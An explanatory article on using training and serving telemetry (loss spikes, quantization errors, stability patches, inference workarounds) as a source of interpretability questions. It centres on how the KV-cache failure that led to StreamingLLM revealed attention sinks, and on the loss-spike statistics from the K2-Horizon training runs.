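# Mining training and deployment telemetry for interpretability anomalies

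## What telemetry is and what interpretability could use it for

Telemetry consists of measurements that a system records automatically while it runs. While a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude) is being trained, software logs its prediction error at every step, the size of the corrections to its parameters and the range of the values inside it. Once the model is in use, other software logs memory use, numerical errors and crashes. Engineers keep these records to prevent expensive training runs from failing and services from going down.

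Interpretability is the study of what a trained network computes internally and how. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain that it is needed because developers specify how a model learns but leave what it learns to training.

Engineering records could give interpretability researchers questions to study by revealing anomalies, which are measurements, failures or needed fixes that the accepted account of how the model works does not predict. Two examples are attention sinks, which are tokens (usually the first in a text) that receive large attention weight whatever their content, and outlier dimensions, which are fixed coordinates of the model's internal vectors with values far larger than the rest. Both are widespread in language models, but researchers studied them widely only after they had caused engineering failures.

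### How a language model turns text into a loss

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. During training, software measures the error in these probabilities against the token that actually follows, and an optimizer adjusts the model's parameters to make that token more probable. The optimizer uses the gradient, which is the rate at which the error changes with each parameter. Training logs typically record the gradient's overall length, called the gradient norm.

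The error on one token is its cross-entropy loss, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. A token with probability 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 nats. Giving equal probability to each of 50,000 vocabulary entries results in a loss of 10.8 nats, so a loss of 20 means the model did far worse than if it had treated every entry as equally likely. Logs usually hold only the average over a batch. In a batch of a million tokens, a rise of 100 nats in one token's loss raises the average by only 0.0001 nats.

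Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers, for each token position. Every layer takes this vector *h* as input and adds its own output back, first from an attention module and then from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that treats each position separately:

*h′* = *h* + Attn(*h*)

*h″* = *h′* + MLP(*h′*)

The running vector is called the residual stream. Its value at any depth is the token's starting vector plus every output added so far, so researchers can examine how much each component contributed. This also matters to engineers, because a very large number from an early layer stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it.

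Attention moves information between positions. Each attention module contains several heads. A head computes a query vector for the current token, and a key vector and a value vector for each token available to it. Each available token's score is the dot product of the query and that token's key, divided by the square root of their dimension. Softmax turns the scores into weights by raising *e* to each score and dividing each result by the total, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head adds up the value vectors in those proportions. The weights always sum to one, even when none of the available tokens is relevant.

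Normalization layers keep the numbers in a workable range. A common form divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries, then multiplies each entry by a learned gain. All entries share one divisor, so a single extreme entry shrinks the others. If one entry of a 4,096-entry vector is 1,000 and the rest are 1, the divisor is about 15.7 and each ordinary entry falls to about 0.06 before the gain is applied. Barez and colleagues leave normalization out of their equations because, for a fixed input, it is close to a rescaling that can be folded into the neighbouring weights. This simplification is reasonable for tracing many circuits, but it omits one of the operations in which extreme values matter most.

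The output layer multiplies the final residual stream by a matrix with one row per vocabulary entry. Softmax turns the resulting scores, called logits, into next-token probabilities. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the loss alone does not determine the logits' overall level.

All of this arithmetic runs in number formats with limited precision. Floating-point formats work like scientific notation in binary. Exponent bits set the scale, and fraction bits set the detail. The gaps between the numbers a format can represent double at every power of two. FP32 uses 32 bits, BF16 uses 16, and FP8 uses 8 in one of two common layouts.

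| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Gap just above 1 | Gap just above 256 | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 0.0000001 | 0.00003 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 0.008 | 2 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 0.125 | 32 | 448 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 5 | 2 | 0.25 | 64 | 57,344 |

If a coordinate of the residual stream holds 300 in BF16 and a layer adds 0.5, the result rounds back to 300 and the layer's contribution is lost. Engineers accept such errors because using fewer bits saves memory and time. Quantization, which means storing or computing weights and activations with fewer bits, works well when the values are similar in size and badly when a few are much larger than the rest.

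### Four kinds of record

Four kinds of engineering record could carry clues about a model's internals:

- A per-token loss spike records the tokens on which the prediction error jumped far above its recent level, and the training step at which it did so.
- A quantization error map records how much error reduced precision causes, by layer, channel or token.
- An inference workaround is code in serving software that avoids a failure without explaining it.
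- A stability patch records a change that developers made to the loss, architecture, optimizer or precision to stop training from diverging.

Strictly speaking, only the loss records and error maps are telemetry. Patches and workarounds are traces of human decisions, scattered through code, change histories and technical reports. They show that someone encountered a problem, but often reveal little about what it was.

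### The proposal

The idea is to treat these records as standing data for interpretability, in five steps.

1. Log the measurements finely enough to locate an event by token and layer, and keep the input and a checkpoint (a saved copy of the parameters) so that someone can reproduce it.
2. Detect departures from the expected range by a fixed rule. For patches and workarounds, this means searching code and its history.
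3. Sort the anomalies by likely cause, such as bad data, faulty hardware, a software bug, a limit of the number format or something the network has learned.
4. Explain the anomalies that seem to come from the network itself, by proposing a mechanism and testing it with interventions, for example removing a component and measuring what changes.
5. Feed the tested explanation back to the engineers, who may be able to replace a patch with a remedy for the cause.

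Sorting anomalies is hard because unrelated causes can leave the same trace. For example, the tutorial *How to visualize training dynamics in neural networks* explains that the loss can rise because a batch of training data is gibberish or because the model is developing a basic ability, such as learning from context. An engineer cannot tell which has happened from the loss curve alone.

No published work appears to set out all five steps as one programme. The nearest is Verma (2026), *What Broke & Why*, a book on reinforcement-learning post-training, in which developers reward a model for successful answers. Verma's rule, "Re-Mine Before Re-Run", is that the cheapest experiment can often be done with old checkpoints and logs. Verma therefore catalogued about 14 terabytes of existing checkpoints, then the logs, and ran small measurement scripts over them. The toolkit tracks, among other things,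 how far each layer's residual-stream statistics drift, and it added about 9% to the cost of the experiments. The book also catalogues failures by signal, time of onset, root cause and first fix, which is close to the sorting step. One of its forensic cases is a useful warning, because a "not a number" error, the marker for invalid arithmetic, turned out to be a masking bug and revealed nothing about the network. The book covers reinforcement learning on one or a few processors, and its catalogue is meant for getting broken runs working again.

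Other papers each cover a single step. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (2026) presents a system for logging a model's internal states while it serves requests, and interpretability is one of the system's intended uses. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) suggests that fine-grained logs matter. It tested whether language models could forecast 682 real public training runs from the first 20% of each. Every method lost most of its forecasting skill on sparse logs, and no monitor reliably detected failures in advance.

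Detection has more precedents. *K2-V2* (2025), the technical report on an openly documented model, names loss spikes, gradient norms and parameter norms as its key signals and flags spikes by their distance from a rolling median. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) applies a similar test to the losses of individual tokens. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) introduce POLCA, a method for finding sudden improvements that the averaged loss hides. They propose using it for interpretability without concepts chosen in advance.

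### The usual order of work

Most interpretability research instead starts with a question the researcher has chosen, then looks for the parts of the network that answer it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes the standard procedure for finding a circuit, a set of components that together produce a behaviour. The researcher picks a task the model can do, assembles a dataset for it, intervenes on components to see which ones matter, and then works out what each one does. But people define the task, and the network may not divide its computation the same way. The paper also criticises "streetlight interpretability", the deliberate choice of tasks that are simple to define and study, and reports that attempts on arbitrary tasks have gone less well. Probes, which are classifiers that predict a chosen concept from the model's activations,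 have a similar limit. They need labelled examples, so they find only concepts that somebody was already looking for.

Sparse dictionary learning depends less on what researchers decide to look for in advance, so it can turn up concepts they didn't expect. It trains a small network to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a very long list, and researchers then inspect the directions to see what they respond to. But the method assumes that concepts are directions and that only a few are active at once. Whatever doesn't fit ends up in the reconstruction error, which can be large. When researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million entries, the loss rose to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The dictionary's training data also matter. Dictionaries trained on chat data had a good entry for refusing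 harmful requests, which those trained on general text mostly lacked.

An engineer who finds that one layer cannot run in 8 bits was not trying to confirm a theory about that layer, and this independence is the main attraction of mining telemetry for anomalies. But telemetry has its own bias, because it covers only what engineers chose to measure, and they build workarounds only where something caused a problem. A mechanism that runs smoothly in every number format may leave no trace.

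Even a purpose-built internal measure can miss a large change. In one of Verma's experiments, a 14-billion-parameter model's score on a competition mathematics test fell from 45.8% to 22.2% after reinforcement learning that updated all its weights. The measured drift in its attention heads was only about twice that of a comparison run that lost no accuracy. At best, then, mining telemetry would supplement the usual order of work. Barez and colleagues allow for such a use when they note that behavioural anomalies can motivate a mechanistic investigation.

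### Developmental interpretability and the study of training

The closest established research treats training itself as evidence. In the post *Interpretability Creationism*, Naomi Saphra objected to the habit of studying only finished models. She suggested that researchers repeat any analysis of the final checkpoint on several earlier ones to see whether the explanation still holds. In Quanta Magazine (2025), she adapted a geneticist's remark that nothing in biology makes sense except in the light of evolution, saying that for AI, the light is stochastic gradient descent, the basic training algorithm.

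Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, turn this into a programme for the field with three goals of rising difficulty: to predict a model's properties from its training, to intervene during training, and to design training that reliably produces the desired properties. They criticise developers for patching unwanted behaviour without asking how it arose. When the image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", OpenAI secretly appended words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts and left the underlying bias in place. Developers do much the same with numerical problems when they use stability patches and inference workarounds.

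Developmental interpretability is the most mathematical branch of this work. *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2023) proposed understanding a network through its phase transitions, when its internal structure changes qualitatively during training. One of its two main examples was the induction head, an attention head that helps the model continue repeated patterns, such as predicting C after A B C A B. As Barez and colleagues recount, Olsson and colleagues found in 2022 that these heads form in a narrow window, roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens into training. The overall loss curve shows only a small bump in that window. The change is much clearer in the loss at the 500th token of a text minus the loss at the 50th, a measure designed to isolate how much the model gains from extra context. Olsson and colleagues tested the cause by altering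 the architecture so that induction heads could form within a single layer. One-layer models then gained an ability they otherwise never develop, and the transition came earlier in deeper models.

This is the best available example of a bump in a training log with a tested mechanistic explanation. However, researchers had already found induction heads in very small models and knew what to look for, so the research did not start from the bump.

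To detect transitions in general, Hoogland and colleagues used singular learning theory, a branch of statistics founded by Sumio Watanabe. Its central quantity is the local learning coefficient, λ. As ε shrinks, the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the trained model's shrinks roughly like ε^λ. If the data determine each of *d* parameters, λ is *d*/2, and any direction in which the parameters can move without changing the loss contributes nothing. For example, a loss of (*u* + *v*)² stays the same when *u* rises and *v* falls by the same amount, so two parameters give a λ of only 1/2. A change in λ during training suggests that the network has moved to a solution of different complexity.

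We don't yet know how well such geometry tracks real mechanisms. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, checked it against a bracket-matching circuit in Pythia-1B, an open model with 154 public checkpoints. They identified the circuit by interventions alone, then measured the loss geometry around each of the model's 144 components. Between adjacent checkpoints, changes in a component's curvature, which governs λ in the simplest cases, correlated with changes in its causal effect (median partial rank correlation 0.51). Most of this correlation came from a trend shared across the whole model, so curvature of this kind is better evidence of when something changed than of where. Barez and colleagues add that the evidence for λ is largely retrospective, since nobody has yet used it to predict a transition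 in advance.

Hoogland and colleagues listed four ways in which their own research agenda could fail. Transitions might account for too little of what a network learns, or be too frequent for anyone to triage. They might involve most of the model at once, or produce structures too isolated to explain the whole model. Having too many events is at least as serious a problem for telemetry, because bugs and bad data add false alarms. Developmental researchers can also choose what to measure and when to save a checkpoint, whereas researchers using telemetry have only what engineers chose to record. But telemetry takes little extra effort to collect, and it also covers the period after training, including the error maps and workarounds that engineers produce when they compress and deploy a finished model.

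## How a serving failure revealed attention sinks

The discovery of attention sinks is the best-known case of a deployment failure leading to a finding about what happens inside transformers. The failure involved the KV cache, where serving software stores the key and value vectors of earlier tokens while a model generates text. Every attention head needs these vectors to predict each new token, and recomputing them each time would be slow. The cache grows with every token, so a long enough conversation exhausts the memory. An obvious remedy is window attention, which keeps only the keys and values of the most recent tokens.

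In the summer of 2023, Guangxuan Xiao, an intern at Meta, was trying to make models handle conversations longer than their training texts. He recounts in MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable* that window attention turned fluent output into nonsense as soon as the first few tokens left the cache. The failure was puzzling because the lost tokens were often a start-of-text marker or a word like "the", and the cache still held all the recent text.

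### The failure and the fix

*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) measured the collapse as perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average per-token loss. A perplexity of 5 means the model is about as uncertain as if five tokens were equally likely. The paper tested Llama-2-13B, an open model from Meta, on a 65,000-token book with a cache that held 1,024 tokens.

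| Cache contents | Perplexity | Average loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 most recent tokens | 5,158.07 | 8.55 |
| First 4 tokens and 1,020 most recent | 5.40 | 1.69 |
| 4 line breaks in place of the first 4 tokens, and 1,020 most recent | 5.60 | 1.72 |

The model might have needed the opening words for their meaning, or it might have learned to depend on their position. Replacing the words with line breaks, which removed the meaning but kept the position, barely raised perplexity, so the model depended on position. Attention maps of the smaller Llama-2-7B supported this, showing that heads throughout the model beyond the first two layers put much of their weight on the first token, whatever the text. Xiao named such tokens attention sinks, after the graph-theory term for a node that has incoming edges but no outgoing ones.

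The resulting method, StreamingLLM, permanently keeps the first four tokens alongside a moving window of recent ones. With it, models from four families ran stably over 4 million tokens, up to 22.2 times faster than when the software recomputed the window for every new token. The method doesn't extend the model's memory, since the model can't use text that has left the window.

### Where unused attention goes

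Xiao and colleagues attribute the sink to softmax. Many heads perform a narrow task, such as linking a direct object to its verb, that most tokens don't require. But a head's weights must add up to one, so they can't all be zero. The head's output can still be close to zero if one token receives nearly all the weight and has a value vector near zero. Researchers call this a no-op, the programming term for an instruction that does nothing.

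Suppose a head has nothing to fetch for the current token. The first token gets a score of 5, and three ordinary tokens, A, B and C, get scores of 1, 0 and 0. Each value vector has only two entries, to keep the arithmetic short.

| Token | Score | Value vector | Weight with the first token cached | Weight after dropping it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | (0.02, −0.01) | 0.969 | none |
| A | 1 | (2, 1) | 0.018 | 0.576 |
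| B | 0 | (−1, 3) | 0.007 | 0.212 |
| C | 0 | (1, −2) | 0.007 | 0.212 |
| Head's output | | | (0.05, 0.01) | (1.15, 0.79) |

With the first token in the cache, the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Without it, the scores of A, B and C are unchanged, but their weights are 32 times as large and the output vector is about 25 times as long. In general, removing a token with weight *a* multiplies every other weight by 1/(1 − *a*). When this happens in many heads at once, later layers receive input unlike anything they received in training.

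The head can still retrieve a relevant token's value despite the sink. If A's score rises from 1 to 9, its weight becomes 0.98 and the output is (1.96, 0.98), which is close to A's value vector.

Xiao and colleagues suggest that the first tokens take on this role because every later token can attend to them. They explain that Llama-2 needed four because developers cut its training text into chunks at arbitrary points, so no single token always came first. To test this, they trained small models with 160 million parameters. A standard model had a perplexity of 18.49 with one initial token in the cache and 18.05 with two. A model trained with the same learned sink token at the start of every sample reached 18.01 with that token alone.

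They also tried adding 1 to the softmax denominator, so that a head's weights could sum to less than one. This is equivalent to adding a token whose key and value are both zero. In this test, the model still relied on its initial tokens, with a perplexity of 19.90 when the cache kept one of them and 18.01 when it kept four. OpenAI's open models of 2025 have a learned sink term in each head rather than a fixed one, and serving software has to support it.

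### When sinks form in training

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, investigated which training conditions produce sinks. They counted a head as a sink head if the first token received more than 30% of its attention on average. By this measure, 99% of the heads in LLaMA3-8B were sink heads on ordinary text and 91% were on random tokens. The figure fell to zero when the input was a single repeated token, because every position then has the same internal state as the first and attention spreads across them.

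In the 60-million-parameter models that Gu and colleagues trained, sinks emerged between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of a 20,000-step run. Lower learning rates delayed them, and they did not form when there was too little training data. The data also affected where they formed. When the researchers replaced the first two tokens of every training sample with random ones, the sink moved mostly to the second token.

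Their best evidence for the no-op account came from giving each head an extra learned key whose value was fixed at zero. The sink moved from the first token to this extra key, and the model performed about as well as before, so a slot that contributes nothing to the output can serve as the sink. When they replaced softmax with a sigmoid, which doesn't force the weights to sum to one, no sinks formed in models of up to a billion parameters.

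In LLaMA3-8B, the first token's value vectors also fit the account, since they are much shorter than those of other tokens. Its keys are short too, but they still produce high scores because they point in nearly the same direction as the other tokens' queries.

### Sinks without massive activations

Sink tokens usually carry massive activations as well. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how the massive activations help to create the sinks:

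1. The first token can attend only to itself, so in each layer attention applies the same linear map to it in every text. In early layers this steers it towards one particular direction. In the seven models tested, over 98% of vocabulary items developed massive activations when placed first.
2. An early MLP responds to that direction by writing enormous values into a few coordinates. In Llama-2-7B this happens in the second of 32 layers.
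3. A late layer cancels these values with equally large ones of the opposite sign.
4. In between, normalization shrinks all the other coordinates to almost nothing. The result is nearly the same vector whichever token came first.
5. The token's key is therefore nearly constant, and heads can learn queries that match it.

Sun and colleagues attribute this link to pre-norm, the standard design. In this design, each module normalizes its input but adds its output to the residual stream unnormalized, so extreme values can build up. They tested this by training 7-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, with different settings. The sink ratio below is based on the measure that Gu and colleagues introduced.

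| Change to the model or training | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (pre-norm) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Each module's output normalized as well | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Normalization replaced by a bounded function of each entry | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Loss computed only from position 1,024 onwards | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Changing the normalization removed most of the massive activations but left the sinks in place. Computing the loss only at later positions made sinks rarer but increased the largest activation tenfold. Neither phenomenon therefore requires the other. Gu and colleagues had already found sinks without massive activations in the residual stream between layers, in a small model that normalized after each module.

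Sun and colleagues conclude from the last row of the table that sinks mostly help heads ignore distant text when nearby text is enough. They also say developers could remove either phenomenon without making the model worse, but their evidence is perplexity, which may not reveal damage to particular abilities.

### Whether a transformer can do without sinks

Ran-Milo (2026) proves in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* that a sink is unavoidable when a model must output the average of the preceding tokens' vectors at a trigger token and zero everywhere else. Some real heads behave much like this. For example, one in Google's Gemma 7B acts on apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start-of-text marker.

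By the theorem for a single attention layer, for any small ε and δ there is a loss threshold below which every softmax model has a sink, meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ, the start token receives at least 1 − ε of the attention at every non-trigger position. The proof is by contradiction. If an ordinary token kept a fixed share of the attention at a position where the output should be zero, the layer would have to map that token's content to a value vector near zero. But the layer uses the same map at the trigger, where it must use that content to compute the average. Only the start token can take the attention without this conflict, because it has no content of its own.

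With several layers, the theorem guarantees only that a sink appears in at least one layer, at some position. Ran-Milo also constructs a model that solves the task perfectly without a sink, using ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and doesn't make the weights sum to one. The task is synthetic, and the proof covers only networks made entirely of attention layers. It also doesn't establish how many heads in a real model do this kind of work. In Sun and colleagues' run with the loss restricted to later positions, sinks became much rarer and perplexity stayed at 10.1, which suggests that many heads can work without a sink.

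Gated attention gives a head another way to do nothing. If *Y* is the head's output and *X* is the current token's normalized residual-stream vector, the gated output is

*Y′* = *Y* ⊙ σ(*XW*)

where *W* is a learned matrix, σ squeezes each entry to between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. A gate near zero silences the head wherever its attention went.

In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025), Qiu, Wang and colleagues compared more than 30 variants of this idea at Alibaba. The first token's average share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. In a model with 15 billion parameters, perplexity fell from 6.03 to 5.76, a bigger gain than adding a similar number of parameters elsewhere gave. Loss spikes nearly disappeared in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. In another test, a gated model trained normally at a learning rate that made the ungated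 one diverge.

Sun and colleagues then checked which property of the gate mattered. A gate computed from the current token's state cut the sink ratio to 4.5%, but a gate with fixed learned values left it at 42.2%. This supports the no-op account, because only a gate that responds to the current token can switch a head off on tokens where it isn't needed.

Qiu and colleagues set out to learn what gating contributes, and one of their findings was that sinks disappeared. The explanation of sinks helps to show why gating works, but it didn't lead them to this better architecture. In later work, the same group argues that training depends on the rescaling that outliers cause.

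### Had interpretability researchers missed them?

Interpretability researchers had described sinks four years before StreamingLLM. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) examined BERT, an early Google transformer that reads text in both directions. In layers 6 to 10, over half of the attention went to the separator token, which marks the end of a passage, compared with about 1/64 if attention had been spread evenly.

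They first considered whether the separator collects a summary of the passage, but doubted it because the separator attended almost entirely to separators, whereas collecting a summary would require attending to the words. They found that a head linking direct objects to verbs mostly attended to the separator when the current word wasn't a noun. They suggested that heads use the separator as a no-op, and tested this with gradients. From layer 5 onwards, small changes to the attention on the separator had hardly any effect on the loss.

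In the same year, Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, found that 57% of the attention in GPT-2 small went to the first token. In some heads it was more than 97%. They called this "null attention", explained it as the default when there was nothing relevant to attend to, and excluded it from their analysis because it was "not informative". *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models* (2019) suggested making attention easier to interpret by giving models a dedicated null position, much like the sink token that Xiao and colleagues later trained. It left open whether this would also improve performance.

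Others saw the pattern too. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019) reported that in most of the tasks it examined, the token BERT uses for classification attended most to the separator. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) noted that many studies left such special tokens out of their analysis. It warned against drawing conclusions from the remaining attention if the special tokens matter when the model runs, but also cited evidence that they matter less once attention is weighted by the length of the vectors it moves. Later, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* mentioned in passing that these heads often attend to the first token when the current token hasn't appeared before.

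So the pattern, the no-op explanation and a test of it had all been published by 2020. But researchers lacked a reason to think that sinks were important, and the gradient test suggested that they weren't.

The worked example above shows how that test could mislead. If we set the first token's weight to zero and leave the other weights alone, the head's output changes only from (0.05, 0.01) to (0.04, 0.02). A gradient with respect to one attention weight measures this kind of change. But dropping the token from the cache also rescales the other weights, and the output becomes (1.15, 0.79). The output depends heavily on the sink's share of the softmax total and hardly at all on its content. Clark and colleagues tested BERT, which differs from Llama-2 in other ways, but the same arithmetic applies to any softmax head.

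Window attention evicts the first tokens, so using it accidentally tested how a model behaves without them, which earlier researchers had not done. Engineers also had some warning, since Xiao and colleagues credit earlier work on quantization outliers with a similar observation. The pattern was therefore already known, but interest in it grew in 2023. For example, *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) looks for the circuit behind the pattern that Vig and Belinkov had filtered out. This suggests a more modest benefit of mining telemetry than discovering new oddities, since engineering failures can show which known ones have serious consequences.

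### How often would this work?

One objection is survivorship bias. We know about attention sinks because investigating the failure led to a useful finding, and few people write about a cache failure that turned out to be an indexing bug. The hit rate is 10% if three famous findings came from 30 anomalies, but 0.01% if they came from 30,000. There appears to be no published count of anomalies to show which rate is closer.

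This failure was also unusually easy to notice in some models. With a 2,048-token cache, dropping the initial tokens gave MPT-7B a perplexity of 460, compared with 15 when the cache kept one of them. For Falcon-7B the figures were 17.9 and 12.1, and for Pythia-12B they were 21.6 and 12.0. An engineer who had tested only Falcon or Pythia could easily have blamed the shorter context and not investigated further. Other anomalies that nobody investigated may therefore include missed findings, so the famous cases could lead us to overestimate or underestimate how often anomalies lead to findings.

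A fair count would need several things:

- **A random sample.** Researchers should draw it from all the anomalies recorded over some period, before anyone knows how they turned out.
- **A definition of success, fixed in advance.** One option is a mechanism that an intervention has confirmed and that nobody had already described. Sinks would only partly qualify, given what Clark and colleagues had published.
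- **The full cost.** This includes the time spent on anomalies that turned out to be bugs, bad data or faulty hardware.
- **A long follow-up.** Four years passed between the first descriptions of sinks and StreamingLLM.
- **A comparison group.** Researchers of similar skill should spend the same amount of time on questions chosen in the usual way.

The sample would also have to be large. If the true hit rate were 1%, a sample of 200 anomalies would have a 13% chance of containing no hits. Finding none in 200 would rule out only rates above about 1.5%, at the 95% confidence level. The search might still be worthwhile at a rate that low if engineers could dismiss most anomalies within an hour, but not if each one took a week.

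## Loss spikes and per-token loss

Loss spikes are one of the few anomalies that developers count. A loss spike is a sharp rise of the training loss above its recent level, whether or not it recovers. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence describes training six open models with 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters. The team counted 977 spikes in the training histories of the finished models and another 339 in stretches of training that it discarded. It studied when spikes occur and how to recover from them, rather than which parts of the network are involved.

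### How to detect a spike

The loss falls throughout training and fluctuates from step to step, so a fixed threshold soon goes out of date. The team instead used a robust z-score, which it had introduced in *K2-V2*. Let *y*ₜ be the average loss at step *t*, and let *m*ₜ be the median loss over a trailing window *W*(*t*) that covers 1% of the run. Then

MADₜ = median of |*y*ₛ − *m*ₛ| over all steps *s* in *W*(*t*)

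*z*ₜ = (*y*ₜ − *m*ₜ) / (1.4826 × MADₜ)

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the size of a typical fluctuation. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it equal to the standard deviation when fluctuations are normally distributed. Medians are useful here because a few extreme steps barely move them. The same steps would inflate a mean and a standard deviation, which could hide the next spike.

A spike episode starts at the first step with *z* above 5 and ends once *z* has stayed below 2 for three steps in a row. Without this ending condition, a loss that hovered around the starting threshold would count as many spikes.

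In one example from the 375-billion-parameter model, the loss rose from 0.89 to 1.07 for a single step, which gave a *z* of about 15. One unit of *z* was therefore about 0.012 nats, and the threshold of 5 was about 0.06 nats. If the noise were normally distributed, it alone would cross that threshold about once in 3.5 million steps, or once or twice across all six runs. Real training noise may have heavier tails, so some of the smallest episodes could be noise.

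The team calculated these scores afterwards. During the flagship's training, a simpler monitor checked the recent losses every 30 minutes and restarted the run if ten consecutive losses were above 0.97 and at least one was above 1.2. This rule ignores brief spikes, after which the loss usually recovers without help. A researcher who collected only the monitor's alerts would therefore find wide spikes but miss tall, narrow ones.

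### Spikes in six models

After a bad spike, the software or an engineer resumes training from a saved checkpoint and repeats the steps that followed it. *K2-Horizon* calls this a rollback if it rewinds the run by more than 250 steps. The original steps form a discarded branch, which has no effect on the finished model. The K2-Horizon team trained its largest model in two phases with different data.

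| Model | Steps | Episodes kept | Episodes on discarded branches | Share discarded | Share in first 40% of run | Rollbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 3% | 91% | 3 |
| 3.7B | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 0.4% | 46% | 1 |
| 7B | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 21% | 43% | 43 |
| 32B | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 5% | 52% | 13 |
| 36B-A4B | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 9% | 67% | 5 |
| 375B, phase 1 | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 69% | 49% | 29 |
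| 375B, phase 2 | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 35% | 62% | 11 |

In phase 1 of the largest model, 69% of the episodes were on discarded branches, so examining only the final history would miss most of them. But the 184 discarded episodes include duplicates, because a spike counts again each time the run repeats the same steps.

The counts also suggest that the data alone do not cause spikes. The 3.7B and 36B-A4B models saw the same batches at every step and had the same peak learning rate, but the 3.7B had 226 episodes and the 36B-A4B had 33. The 7B and 32B models also shared their batches, and they had 509 and 105 episodes respectively. The 36B-A4B uses a form of gated attention, which Qiu and colleagues found nearly eliminated spikes in their own model. It also differs from the 3.7B in several other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the gate.

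The learning rate seems to affect when spikes occur. In *K2-V2*, where the learning rate declined over the run, the vast majority of spikes came in the first 40% of training. The 0.9B model's rate also declined, and 91% of its episodes came early. The other five models kept their peak rate throughout pre-training, and their spikes continued until late in the run. The K2 team suspects the constant rate is the reason but didn't run a controlled comparison.

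Half of the largest model's phase-1 episodes on the final history lasted four steps or fewer. Their peak *z* had a median of about 17 and a maximum of about 950. Wide spikes were far more damaging. In one that began at step 84,114, the loss rose from about 0.9 to 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 steps. The team rolled training back to step 82,001, and the loss did not rise like that when training passed the same steps again.

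The gradient norm, which most training logs include, gave almost no warning of loss spikes. The team modelled the chance that a spike would start at each step, allowing for how recently the run had spiked or restarted. When the logarithm of the gradient norm was one standard deviation higher over the last ten steps, the odds of a spike starting were 1.9 times as high in the first phase and 1.8 times as high in the second. Including the norm from 11 to 100 steps earlier did not measurably improve the prediction. The rise in the last ten steps may already be part of the spike.

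### A spike that kept coming back

Near step 199,555 of phase 1, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The run resumed from the checkpoint at step 199,500 and spiked again at nearly the same step. Over ten resumes, six attempts got as far as step 199,538, and five of those spiked between steps 199,538 and 199,542. The team then went back to step 196,000, and training passed the same point without a spike. Four later resumes from step 199,500 also passed it. But new spikes soon appeared, and the run resumed from step 200,500 more than forty times before a rollback to step 200,000 got it past them.

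The repeated timing suggests that something in those batches triggered the spike. But if the order of the data stayed the same, the run that started from step 196,000 received the same batches and didn't spike. Small rounding differences between runs could have grown over 3,500 steps and left the model in a different state. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* cites a similar observation from Google's PaLM model, where the same batches caused no spike when training started from a different checkpoint. Such a spike seems to need both a trigger in the data and a model that is already unstable.

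A checkpoint that fails in five attempts out of six is a rare opportunity for interpretability. A researcher could repeat about 40 steps, record the loss on every token, and compare the result with the run that passed. The K2 team instead treats repeated failures as a signal that an engineer should decide how far to roll back.

### From the batch to the token

The average loss of 18 nats near step 199,555 doesn't show how many tokens were affected. It could mean about 17% of the batch if each affected token had a loss of 100 nats, or less than 3% if each had a loss of 610 nats.

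Averaging also dilutes extreme losses on a few tokens:

| Tokens affected | Loss added to each | Rise in the average, batch of 262,144 tokens | Rise in the average, batch of 33.6 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 610 nats | 0.002 nats | 0.00002 nats |
| 0.2% of the batch | 100 nats | 0.2 nats | 0.2 nats |

K2-Horizon's 375B model used the larger batch. With its threshold of about 0.06 nats, roughly 20,000 tokens would each have to gain 100 nats of loss before the detector was triggered. The model could fail completely on a single token at every step without producing a spike.

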